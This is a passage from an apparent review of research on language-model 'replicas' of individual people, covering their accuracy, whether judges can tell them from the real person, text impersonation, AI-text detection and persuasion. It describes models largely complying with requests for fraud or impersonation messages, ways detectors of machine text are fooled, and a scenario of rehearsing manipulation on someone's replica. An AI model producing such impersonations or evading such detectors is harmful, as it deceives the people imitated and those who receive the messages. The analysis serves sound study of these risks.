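Results from decision trees, the older statistical method, support this explanation. Both teams trained trees on the same kind of personal data. At Stanford, the trees predicted survey answers about as well as the best Opus 5.5 replicas. At Columbia, even trees trained on 650 other people's answers to the same question stayed below a correlation of 0.29. Language models can't explain the gap between the two sets of trees, because the trees don't use them. The gap more likely comes from the data, since a person's extraversion score, for example, is little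 help in predicting whether she would share a particular news article.

The replicas also had an advantage in the Columbia comparison, because they needed no answers to the new questions. The trees had to learn from about 180 people's answers to each new question to match the replicas' correlation, and from about 75 people's answers to match their accuracy. Replicas are therefore useful to anyone who wants a rough ranking of people before running a study.

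The two teams also used different kinds of correlation. Peng and colleagues object that the Stanford team compared each person's whole set of answers with her replica's, which makes the replicas look more accurate, as it did with the personality scores. Peng's team calculated the correlation across people for each question, because researchers more often want to know which people are more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate.

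In the Stanford games, the correlation depended heavily on how it was calculated. When Park and colleagues compared each participant's set of choices with their replica's, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.50 for replicas with interviews, surveys or both. When they ranked participants by generosity, it was about 0.11 for the richer replicas. The games were the part of the Stanford study that least resembled the material in the prompts, and the two teams' results are similar on that part.

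The accuracy formulas differ as well. Stanford counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey. Columbia gave partial credit for close answers, which can hide an improvement. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic replicas might answer 3 for both, and full replicas 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so the accuracy is identical, but only the full replicas put the two people in the right order. On the real version of this question, adding the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

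The base model seems to matter least. At Stanford, a newer model improved the demographic replicas as much as the other replicas, and Peng and colleagues got no better results from newer models than from GPT-4.1. But they did not try Opus 5.5, so a stronger model might still get better results from their data.

### The Columbia criticism and Stanford's response

Peng and colleagues had other criticisms of the 2024 version of the original Stanford study. Outsiders could not see the data to check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The study also relied on well-known surveys and experiments that might have been in the model's training data.

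Park and colleagues addressed much of this in the November 2026 version. They removed the 27 survey questions that had near-duplicates in the interviews, and they now let academic researchers apply for access to the participants' questionnaire answers and the replicas' responses. The interviews are still unavailable.

They also reran several of the Columbia tests. For 200 participants, they created generic replicas with no personal data. The demographic replicas agreed with the generic ones on 75% of answers but with the actual person on only 61%, the same failure as at Columbia. Replicas built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic replicas (64%). In a similar test for stereotyping, replicas built from a self-written paragraph leaned towards the demographic prediction by 15.6 percentage points, while those built from interviews and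 surveys leaned towards the person by 3.6.

The gaps in accuracy between groups also shrank. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points with demographic facts alone and 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. The participants' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so some of the gap in accuracy may reflect how consistently people answer. The gap between religious attendance groups was the exception and grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

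Researchers at the two universities report different results on political bias. Columbia's DAPLab, whose contributors include several of the mega-study's authors, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer descriptions of people lead to more progressive answers. Park and colleagues found almost no shift in either direction on 92 questions related to ideology. They did not repeat Columbia's questions about technology, so it is unclear whether richer data would correct the bias on those questions.

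The concern about well-known material is harder to settle. The model can't have seen the participants' private answers in training, so memorisation cannot directly explain why personal data helped so much. But it could have learned which answers tend to go together from decades of published General Social Survey data. All five Stanford experiments also came from published papers, and the replicas reproduced the relative sizes of the effects with a correlation of 0.92. The results of an experiment on dehumanisation and violence count against simple recall, because neither the participants nor the replicas with interviews and surveys showed a clear effect, although the demographic replicas did.

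These reruns show that relevant personal data reduce several of the distortions. Because nearly all the reruns used the same social survey as before, they do not show that replicas can handle unfamiliar questions. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that collecting detailed data would not be worthwhile if the interview covered fashion and the task concerned exercise.

### Predicting a change of mind

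Even on a familiar topic, a replica may have to predict how someone's opinion would respond to new circumstances. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with interviews of 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing density. In each interview, a chatbot asked 8 to 20 questions and followed up on the person's reasons. Participants also answered a separate questionnaire about how they would react to policy changes, for example how they would feel about surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after something had gone wrong.

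The test has 1,742 items. In 356, the model infers a person's present belief, such as whether she thinks more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. In the other 1,386, it predicts her opinion, or the weight she gives to various reasons, after a hypothetical change.

| Source of the prediction | Present beliefs | Reactions to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
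| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best system on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The two columns are scored differently, because a prediction about a change counts as correct if it is within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. A fairer comparison is how far the best system gets from the most common answer's score towards the retest figure, which is 62% of the way for present beliefs and 38% for reactions to a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on reactions, and several other models barely improved on the most common answer.

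Interviews did contain useful information about the individual. Without one, GPT-4o predicted only 39.8% of reactions correctly. Another person's interview on the same topic didn't help (39.3%), and the person's own interview on a different topic helped only a little (44.6%). Li and colleagues conclude that the models match remarks within a topic and don't learn how the person reasons. They may be right, but an interview about cameras also contains less evidence about a person's views on housing, and a human reader might struggle too.

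The models were especially poor at predicting whether a person would change their mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting a change was 49%. When it correctly detected one, it got the direction right 89% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B, a small open model, scored 33% and 84% on the same measures. Both tended to predict that people would keep their present views. Using the full interview instead of the first five exchanges left predictions about changes almost unchanged. It improved the inference of present beliefs by about five points, but that gain is uncertain because the sample was so small.

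The retest figures come from only 13 people, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The participants were also predicting how they would react to imaginary policies, so a replica that disagreed with them might occasionally be right about what they would really think.

This weakness matters to anyone using a replica to rehearse an argument or test a policy, because the replica may describe the person's position correctly but underestimate how readily she would give it up.

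### Personality questionnaires answered from Facebook posts

Many people who have never given a researcher a long interview have left years of posts online. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could read someone's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The 125 participants had each written at least 25 posts, typically about 870 words in total per person. The 60-item questionnaire scores each of five traits from 1 to 5. The team tried GPT-4 and three small open models, all old by late 2026.

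On openness to experience, GPT-4 missed by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for a score drawn at random from the general population's distribution. But a random draw is a weak baseline, because for bell-shaped scores its average error is about 40% larger than that of a program that gives everyone the average score.

Two further checks suggest that GPT-4 had learned little about the individuals. First, the researchers gave the models the questionnaire without any posts. Two of the small models missed openness by 0.47 points, slightly less than GPT-4 did with the posts. Second, the researchers split the users into quarters by their real openness scores. GPT-4's error was 0.2 for the most open quarter and 1.1 for the least open. Most people in this sample rated themselves as very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that answers as if everyone were open will have a low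 average error but be badly wrong about the less open people.

The posts did help in some cases. When all the questions were in one prompt, the posts cut one small model's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, although its answers without them had been unusually bad. Adding more text did not reliably improve the predictions. Di Cursi and colleagues also told the models each person's actual trait scores and asked them to answer accordingly. GPT-4 did this convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism and less evenly for the other traits. The small models still had trouble with people at one or both extremes, so part of the difficulty is acting out an unusual personality, even with an exact description of it.

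### Predicting replies on social media

A replica of a social media user should also be able to predict what she will write next. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave three open models of about 8 billion parameters a post or news article and asked for a particular user's reply. The prompts could include a short biography that another model had inferred, up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, or both. The test covered 650 X users who wrote in English, 650 who wrote in German, and 650 people who commented in Luxembourgish on a news site.

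The team measured how far each predicted reply was in meaning from the real one, on a scale from 0 (same direction of meaning) to 2 (opposite direction). With both kinds of information, Llama 3.1 scored 0.42 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.58 in Luxembourgish. Fine-tuning on the replies of 3,800 other users per language lowered the English score to 0.40 and barely changed the German one.

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning improved the form of the replies but made their content worse. It cut the replies of one model, Ministral, from three times the length of the real ones to about the right length, but their meaning moved slightly further from what the users had written. Someone who checked only whether the replies looked like typical comments would have concluded that the model had improved.

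The models did better with the users' real replies than with the biographies. Once the team had fine-tuned the models, adding a biography to the earlier replies did not help further. This fits Kinzinger and Hartmann's finding that raw answers usually work better than a prose summary.

A replica can also score well on these similarity measures by writing what most people would write. One user replied to a post about a father's death by saying how sorry she was, and the fine-tuned model wrote nearly the same thing. Another post complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The user replied, "Story of my life," while the fine-tuned model wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job." The model's reply had the length and tone of a real comment but took the opposite side.

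The task is also easier than fully simulating a user, because Schwager and colleagues tested only posts the person had replied to. A complete replica would also have to predict which posts the person would ignore.

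## Experiments in which people judge whether a replica is the real person

People who don't know the real person may believe that he or she wrote a replica's reply, even when it takes the opposite side of an argument from the one that person would take. Accuracy tests don't measure how convincing a replica is, so several research teams have asked people to tell replicas from the real people they imitate.

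### Picking out a philosopher's answer

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested the GPT-3 replica of Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions in writing, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. Then 425 people tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

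The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answer 51% of the time, while the team had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. Ordinary participants, who were asked to identify the answer written by a human philosopher, averaged only 1.2 correct choices out of five, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues report.

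Each real answer appeared alongside four from the model, so an expert who ruled out two of the model's answers still had to guess among three. The experts' score therefore doesn't mean that a single answer from the model would fool them half the time. The experts also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which might have shown whether the model had learned Dennett's arguments or only his vocabulary.

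### Chatting with a friend or a replica

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built replicas of 12 people from their message histories and recruited 114 judges who knew them, from acquaintances to close family. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a replica, then decided whether they had been talking to a human or an AI. Some chats started from a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

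The prompted replicas ran on large commercial models, and the fine-tuned ones on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Most versions had a memory system, which summarised the person's past conversations and looked up relevant ones during the chat.

| Who was chatting | Judges thought it was human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.41% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.00% |
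| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.43% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.14% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the largest dataset, no memory | 42.11% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the largest dataset, with memory | 44.44% |
| The real person | 70.53% |

Judges mistook the real person for an AI in three out of ten chats, so a perfect replica would pass as the real person about 70% of the time. The memory system raised ratings on personal topics, but its overall benefit was well within the margin of error. Training cost less than $5 per replica.

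The prompted models received one sample of 15 to 38 messages as a guide to the person's style, while the best fine-tuned models had trained on thousands of examples. Some of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore come from the amount of data.

Prompted replicas tended to sound too polished and enthusiastic, and fine-tuned ones sometimes changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. Judges who asked about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about the person's surroundings consistently identified the replicas. Asking directly whether they were talking to an AI didn't work. Being close to the person didn't help much either, and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. Judges who texted the person often or had more experience with AI did better. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, and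 Shi and colleagues suspect that other people would be easier to fool.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested how well a human can imitate a real person, which the results above don't show. In their game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players at once. One is someone the judge knows, and the other imitates that person. When both players were human, judges picked the right one in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be luck. Judges who guessed wrong still put their chance of being right at 72% on average.

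The team then built a replica of one of the authors, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Judges who had known him for 2 to 13 years picked the replica as the real person over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds. They picked the author himself over the replica in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, random guessing could have produced either result. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him less recognisable.

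The players discussed imaginary emergencies, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so they had little opportunity to ask the kind of question that exposed replicas in *IMPersona*. Some judges noticed that the replica overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and a catchphrase at the wrong moment. One judge became suspicious when the replica ignored being called incompetent, because the author would have objected.

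### Public figures on *Question Time*

The largest experiment, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), used public figures, whom most people know only through the media. The researchers took 520 answers that 112 guests had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions a panel. Half of the guests were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while impersonating the guests.

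The model's prompt contained only the question, the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article and an instruction to reply conversationally in about 200 words. The replica was therefore based on very little information about the guest, although the model may have learned more about the better-known guests during training.

In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 UK adults rated the answers on relevance, coherence and authenticity (how likely the named guest was to have said this in a debate). The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that AI had written some of the answers. The table shows how strongly the ratings favoured the model. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means every comparison favoured the model.

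| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer and the guest's biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

The model did better on every measure, but its lead on authenticity was much smaller when people could compare the answers directly. A score of 0.28 corresponds to roughly a 64–36 split in the model's favour if ties are left out and larger differences count for more. The biography also reduced the lead, even though it was the same paragraph the model had used.

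Herbold and colleagues also attributed real answers to randomly chosen other guests and showed participants those guests' biographies. Participants rated these answers as clearly less authentic than the same answers under the right name, and the gap was even larger compared with the model's answers. People apparently had some idea of what a guest of a given party or profession would say, and the model's answers usually matched it.

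### Convincing answers that misstate a view

Meeting people's expectations is easier than getting someone's position right. Participants who saw both answers judged that about half of the pairs differed in content. The researchers read 50 of these 255 pairs and found 13 in which the guest and the model took different positions. If none of the other pairs contained such a disagreement, the model misstated the guest's position in about one answer in eight:

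13/50 × 255/520 = 13%

In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the model answered the question and the guest dodged it. A direct answer seems more relevant, but it attributes a position to a politician who may have good reasons for not taking one.

The authenticity ratings were useless for spotting these errors because they were almost unrelated to whether the two answers had the same content (a correlation of −0.16). Co-author Annette Hautli-Janisz warns in a University of Passau statement that someone could exploit this to spread misinformation about a speaker's views. The experiment did not test deliberate misrepresentation, since the prompt did not specify which position the model should take.

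People who know the real person seem to be better judges. Guo and colleagues had two groups rank their volunteer's real and simulated replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Five strangers, who had read a basic profile, ranked some of the simulated replies first at least as often as the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. This is a small study of one person, but in the Dennett experiment, too, specialists and philosophy readers did far better than the general public.

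The *Question Time* study did not find this pattern. Participants who said they were familiar with a guest gave much the same ratings as everyone else, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. People who are familiar with a politician also may not know her position on a particular question. A company that asks strangers whether a replica sounds right will therefore learn little about whether it represents the person correctly.

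### What a fair comparison needs

Participants read transcripts of the *Question Time* guests speaking live on television, whereas the model produced finished prose. Steffen Herbold conceded in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the setting was "a bit unfair" and that the team had expected the model to be more coherent. Further analysis ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations for the authenticity ratings. But the guests also used phrases like "I think" far more often, and the model repeated more of the question's wording, which may have made its answers look more relevant.

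A better test would compare the model's prose with something the guests had written, such as articles or replies to constituents. The Dennett experiment did compare writing with writing, so untidy speech can't explain why its experts struggled. The judges should also include people who know the guest's record, and should judge whether the answer states the right position as well as whether it sounds authentic. The guests could help judge the position, because a single live answer is an imperfect record of what someone thinks.

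Whether to warn the judges about AI depends on what the researchers want to find out. The judges in *IMPersona* knew they might be talking to a machine and became suspicious even of real friends. The *Question Time* participants were not warned, so their situation was closer to that of someone who comes across a politician's quote online.

The models in all these experiments were old by late 2026. Newer ones are better at passing for human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4.5 played an invented character and judges took it for a human in 73% of games. However, *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on personality clones, points out that such tests don't measure whether a model can pass as a particular person.

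Newer models also accept longer prompts, so a prompted replica could now draw on years of messages instead of a few dozen, and fine-tuning may have lost some of its advantage. With web access, a replica could look up a politician's voting record or the latest halftime show, but not a private person's unrecorded opinions. A newer model made the Stanford replicas only slightly more accurate, so replicas may well become more convincing faster than they become more accurate.

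### The argument that text impersonation is neglected

Iofinova and colleagues argue that researchers and lawmakers have focused on fake images, video and voices and overlooked imitations of how a person writes. Their examples are a 2024 Microsoft report on abusive AI content, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and several laws whose definitions of deepfakes leave out text.

The evidence Iofinova and colleagues present includes a study of the email imitator. Human evaluators rated more than half of the messages from models trained on 75 emails as genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. Iofinova and colleagues add that criminals can use material that is off limits to researchers, such as private correspondence from hacked organisations. Published research may therefore underestimate what is possible.

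No company can oversee a model that runs on a private laptop. A fraudster or an acquaintance with a grudge could use one to impersonate someone. A fake message can harm both the person who receives it and the person it imitates, who may lose a friend or a job over words she never wrote.

Iofinova and colleagues also asked five models from 2024 to write four messages that someone could use to defraud people or damage relationships. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted much, and even it wrote one of them as requested. This was a very small test, and some of the messages, such as an angry resignation letter, would be harmless coming from the real sender. The request alone often doesn't show whether the user is the named sender, so better refusals would solve only part of the problem.

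One of the four objections the paper answers is that fraud by text already exists and personalisation doesn't make it worse. Iofinova and colleagues accept that nobody has measured the additional harm well, but they consider the threat credible enough to act on now. *IMPersona* gives them some support, since a small model that anyone can download fooled more acquaintances than the commercial models did. But people's judgements in a three-minute chat about pizza are weak evidence of how many would give money to a fraudster.

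Another objection is that the proper solution is cryptographic signatures, which let software check who sent a message. Iofinova and colleagues agree that signatures would help, but adoption has been slow. Signatures also wouldn't stop an acquaintance who can use the victim's own phone or laptop.

The remaining objections are that every new technology brings risks and defences will follow in time, and that preventing misuse isn't a scientist's job. Iofinova and colleagues reply that nobody can recall an open model after its release, so waiting for defences is risky. They also say that the people developing these methods are best placed to see the risks early, and that many of them work for companies rather than in traditional research.

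Their proposals include stricter controls on who can download open models and a unique hidden mark in each downloaded copy, so that investigators could trace unauthorised copies to their source. These measures might help with future models but would not affect the copies people already have.

### Detecting imitations

Herbold and colleagues found that an existing type of software for detecting machine-written text could separate the real *Question Time* answers from the model's with 89% accuracy. In practice, this would still produce many false alarms. Suppose the detector is equally accurate on real and fake text, and 10 of 1,000 quotes are fake. It would catch about 9 of the fakes but also flag about 109 of the 990 real quotes, so only about 8% of flagged quotes would be fake.

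The *Question Time* answers were also a fairly easy case, because the model's style was so unlike live speech. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on literary and blog texts and on language models' imitations of them. It found that some features that normally distinguish human from machine writing were reversed when a model imitated a personal style, so a detector that relies on them will tend to mistake the imitation for human writing.

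Detectors can also fail after small changes to how a model chooses its words. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 configurations, some of which made nearly perfect detectors useless. Many emails and posts are also too short to test reliably.

Detectors can also mistake human writing for machine writing when the human text has been altered. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for altering only the machine-written text, even though people routinely use grammar checkers and formatting tools on their own writing. When the researchers altered both kinds of text, one change invisible to readers led detectors to flag up to 98% of the human documents as machine-written. A person could therefore have trouble convincing others that she wrote a message herself.

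Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish whether a message is an impersonation. A politician may approve a statement that her staff drafted with AI, and a person can forge a message without AI. Someone who doubts a message can contact the supposed sender another way or, like the successful judges in *IMPersona*, ask about the sender's current surroundings.

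## Experiments on persuasion, and whether a replica helps to manipulate its original

An impersonator uses a replica to deceive people who know its original. Someone could also use a replica against the original herself. Suppose a man wants his sister to give up her share of their late mother's house. He builds a replica from years of her emails, tries different ways of asking until the replica agrees, and sends her the version that worked. The worry about such cases rests on three premises:

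1. A replica predicts how its original would react to a message.
2. An operator can try any number of messages on the replica without her knowledge.
3. The message that does best on the replica will sway her more than the message he would otherwise have sent.

If all three are true, anyone with enough of a person's data can gain an advantage over her that she cannot see.

Weidinger and colleagues described this use in 2021, with personalised election messages as their example. They compared it to a method of attacking neural networks. An attacker who cannot inspect a network builds a similar one, finds inputs that fool the copy, and tries them on the real network. Such attacks work when the two networks have the same weaknesses. A replica might instead have the weaknesses of the language model it runs on, in which case a message that persuades the replica might not persuade the person.

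Weidinger and colleagues also mention a negotiating program from 2017 that simulated how the rest of a conversation might go before choosing its next message. But it had learned from negotiations among many people, so it simulated a typical opponent rather than the one it faced.

An operator can almost certainly test many messages on a replica in secret. A thousand attempts on a language model cost little, and the real person never sees the failures, whereas a clumsy attempt on her directly may put her on her guard. It is unclear whether the replica's reactions match hers and how much an operator gains by relying on them.

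### Persuasion and manipulation

Even if the argument succeeds, swaying someone does not always mean manipulating her. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. By this standard, rehearsing on a replica is not manipulative in itself. A doctor might test several honest explanations of a treatment on a replica of her patient and use the clearest one. The patient could still weigh the reasons and refuse. The brother would be manipulating his sister if he found that appeals to guilt swayed the replica and then invented a debt she owed him.

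Manipulation can also work without deception. The brother might write nothing false but send his request on the anniversary of their mother's death, when his sister is least able to think it over. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a report that Facebook had technology to identify teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless", although the company said it had never offered this to advertisers. An advertisement timed for such a moment could be accurate. A fuller definition would therefore count influence as manipulation if it works by deceiving someone or by exploiting a weakness that stops them from weighing the reasons.

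Most experiments measure how much people's opinions or donations change and reveal little about why. They can show whether personal data make a message more persuasive, but an honest message can also be persuasive, so this does not by itself show manipulation.

### Predicting how one person reacts to a message

Health researchers have come closest to testing whether replicas can predict reactions to messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying or planning to quit. Each smoker had rated ten messages on questions such as how much the message would help them quit. A replica received the smoker's profile and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three. The best replicas predicted 45% to 49% of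 the ratings exactly on a five-point scale, compared with at most 39% for models that weren't given the person's earlier ratings.

A smoker's seven ratings show whether she tends to rate everything highly. A replica that had learned only this would beat models without the ratings, but it would not help choose a message for her. The older statistical methods in the comparison used only facts about the smoker, such as age and cigarettes per day, so they could not account for her rating habits. A fairer comparison would have been with a method that always predicts each smoker's own average rating.

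Han and colleagues also had the models choose shortlists of 5 to 25 messages. Smokers had rated these messages higher than a random selection, and the average rating was within half a point of that for the best possible shortlist. This suggests that the models can recognise messages that people in general will like. With only three withheld ratings per smoker, the data are of little use for judging which message would suit each smoker.

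People may also like a message that does not affect them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not capture a message's effect on behaviour. In experiments reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of chatbots that discussed charitable giving. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

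In tests, replicas have often mispredicted how people react to different wordings. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 full profiles of participants in two of the Columbia experiments, about 127,000 characters per person. The model predicted how each participant would respond if they had to opt in to organ donation or a green energy tariff, and if they had to opt out. Its predictions produced substantially biased estimates of the wording's effect in both experiments. Peng and colleagues also found that writing about gratitude or a lack of control changed the replicas' reported emotions more than the participants'.

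If a replica exaggerated the effect of every message by the same factor, an operator could still use it to pick the best one. Uneven error is a more serious problem. The Columbia replicas, for example, reacted strongly to a default in a classic experiment but did not react to one in a new experiment. *HugAgent* found that models also tend to underestimate how readily people change their minds.

### Messages tailored to demographics and personality

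Researchers have run many more experiments on microtargeting, which means choosing or writing messages to suit the recipient's characteristics. These experiments test whether personal data make messages more effective, usually with much less data than a replica would have.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word political arguments for 8,587 Americans in 2023. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine details about them, such as age, religion and party. Others read an argument written for a general audience or one tailored to false details about them.

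| Message | Shift in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General audience | 6.20 |
| Tailored to true facts | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false facts | 3.12 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Using nine facts instead of one made no clear difference either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of the groups people belonged to. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with two critics that the result does not rule out effective personalised persuasion by AI. They tested one model with one style of prompt, and both are now old.

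In the third row, the message tailored to false facts did significantly worse than the general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for donation appeals. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its experiments, while correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one. An operator who trusts an inaccurate replica may therefore write a less effective message than he would with no information.

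Experiments on matching messages to personality have more often found a benefit. Simchon and colleagues showed British participants ten political advertisements and measured how open they were to new experiences. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its style matched their openness. The effect was less than half as large when ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements for more and less open readers. With the older GPT-3, it was too small to distinguish from chance. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* followed up with similar advertisements and found that the benefit remained after a warning.

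*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports another set of experiments in which ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when they matched people's psychological profiles, even if people knew that AI had written them. The effects varied by trait and subject. Since replicas often reproduce personality better than specific opinions, matching personality may be the most promising way to target an individual. But Simchon and colleagues measured only ratings, so their studies do not show that the matched advertisements changed anyone's views.

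Conversations have produced mixed results too. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The largest test suggests that personal data makes a model slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The team tried three ways of using personal data, including putting a person's opinion and their reasons for it in the prompt. On average, using the data moved people's opinions a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to provide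 plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

The personal data may have added so little because the model could get much of the same information from the conversation. For example, when a person explains why she opposes a policy, the model can respond to her specific reasons.

### What information and speed leave for personal knowledge to add

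More recent work also suggests that AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments in which AI models and people tried to change strangers' views by text. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

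The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The limit also reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

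The models' advantage was also statistically significant in 45 of 49 groups that the researchers defined by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology. Personal data can therefore improve persuasion less, because an approach that works on almost everyone does not need a replica to adapt it.

How much a replica could add depends on why more claims persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or more claims might increase the chance that people come across the argument that most persuades them. If the last explanation is right, a good replica could identify the three claims out of 37 that would persuade a particular person, and a short text message might then persuade them as well as a long conversation. If people are simply impressed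 by a long list, cutting it to the three best claims would weaken the message.

The results also make persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). People could inspect the reasons they received, but they were poor at telling which were true.

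### Choosing the best of ten messages

A simple model shows how much an operator could gain from a replica. Suppose he has ten possible messages, and their true effects on one person follow a bell curve. The largest of ten random values from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An operator who knew the true effects could gain that much by picking the best message instead of a random one. If he has only predictions, he gains a fraction of it equal to r, the correlation between the predicted and true effects:

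gain = 1.54 × r × the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects

The table uses an assumed spread of 2 points on a 100-point opinion scale. The multiplier rises from 1.54 to 2.51 with 100 messages and to 3.24 with 1,000.

| Messages tried on the replica | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 5.2 points |

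Accuracy matters more than the number of attempts. Choosing among three messages with r = 0.8 gains about 1.4 points, more than choosing among 1,000 with r = 0.2. Endless secret rehearsal therefore helps little when the replica is poor.

The r in this formula must be calculated across the effects of different messages on the same person, and the accuracy studies don't report that figure. The correlation of 0.20 in the Columbia mega-study was calculated across different people's answers to the same question. A replica might correctly predict that Anna is more trusting than Ben, but not which of ten messages would work best on Anna. The Stanford team did compare many answers from the same person, but predicting what she thinks about banks and courts is different from predicting what would change her mind.

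Comparing the chosen message with a random one may also overstate the replica's usefulness, because a campaign could instead test its ten messages on strangers and send everyone the most effective one. Suppose half the variance in the messages' effects on Anna is shared by everyone and half is peculiar to her. The results of a perfect test on strangers would then correlate with the effects on Anna at √0.5, or 0.71. Choosing a message this way would gain 2.2 points over a random one without using any information about her.

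Suppose the campaign adds a replica of Anna whose predictions of the peculiar half correlate with the truth at 0.2. The combined correlation is √(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.72, and the gain increases by only 0.04 points. If the replica's correlation were 0.8, the gain would increase by 0.6 points.

In politics, the shared part of a message's effect may be even larger. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages persuade different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes from earlier work that targeted messages are rarely more effective than the single best message for everyone. The brother who wants the house, by contrast, cannot test his messages on strangers. But he has known his sister all her life, so to help him, a replica would have to predict her reactions better than he can.

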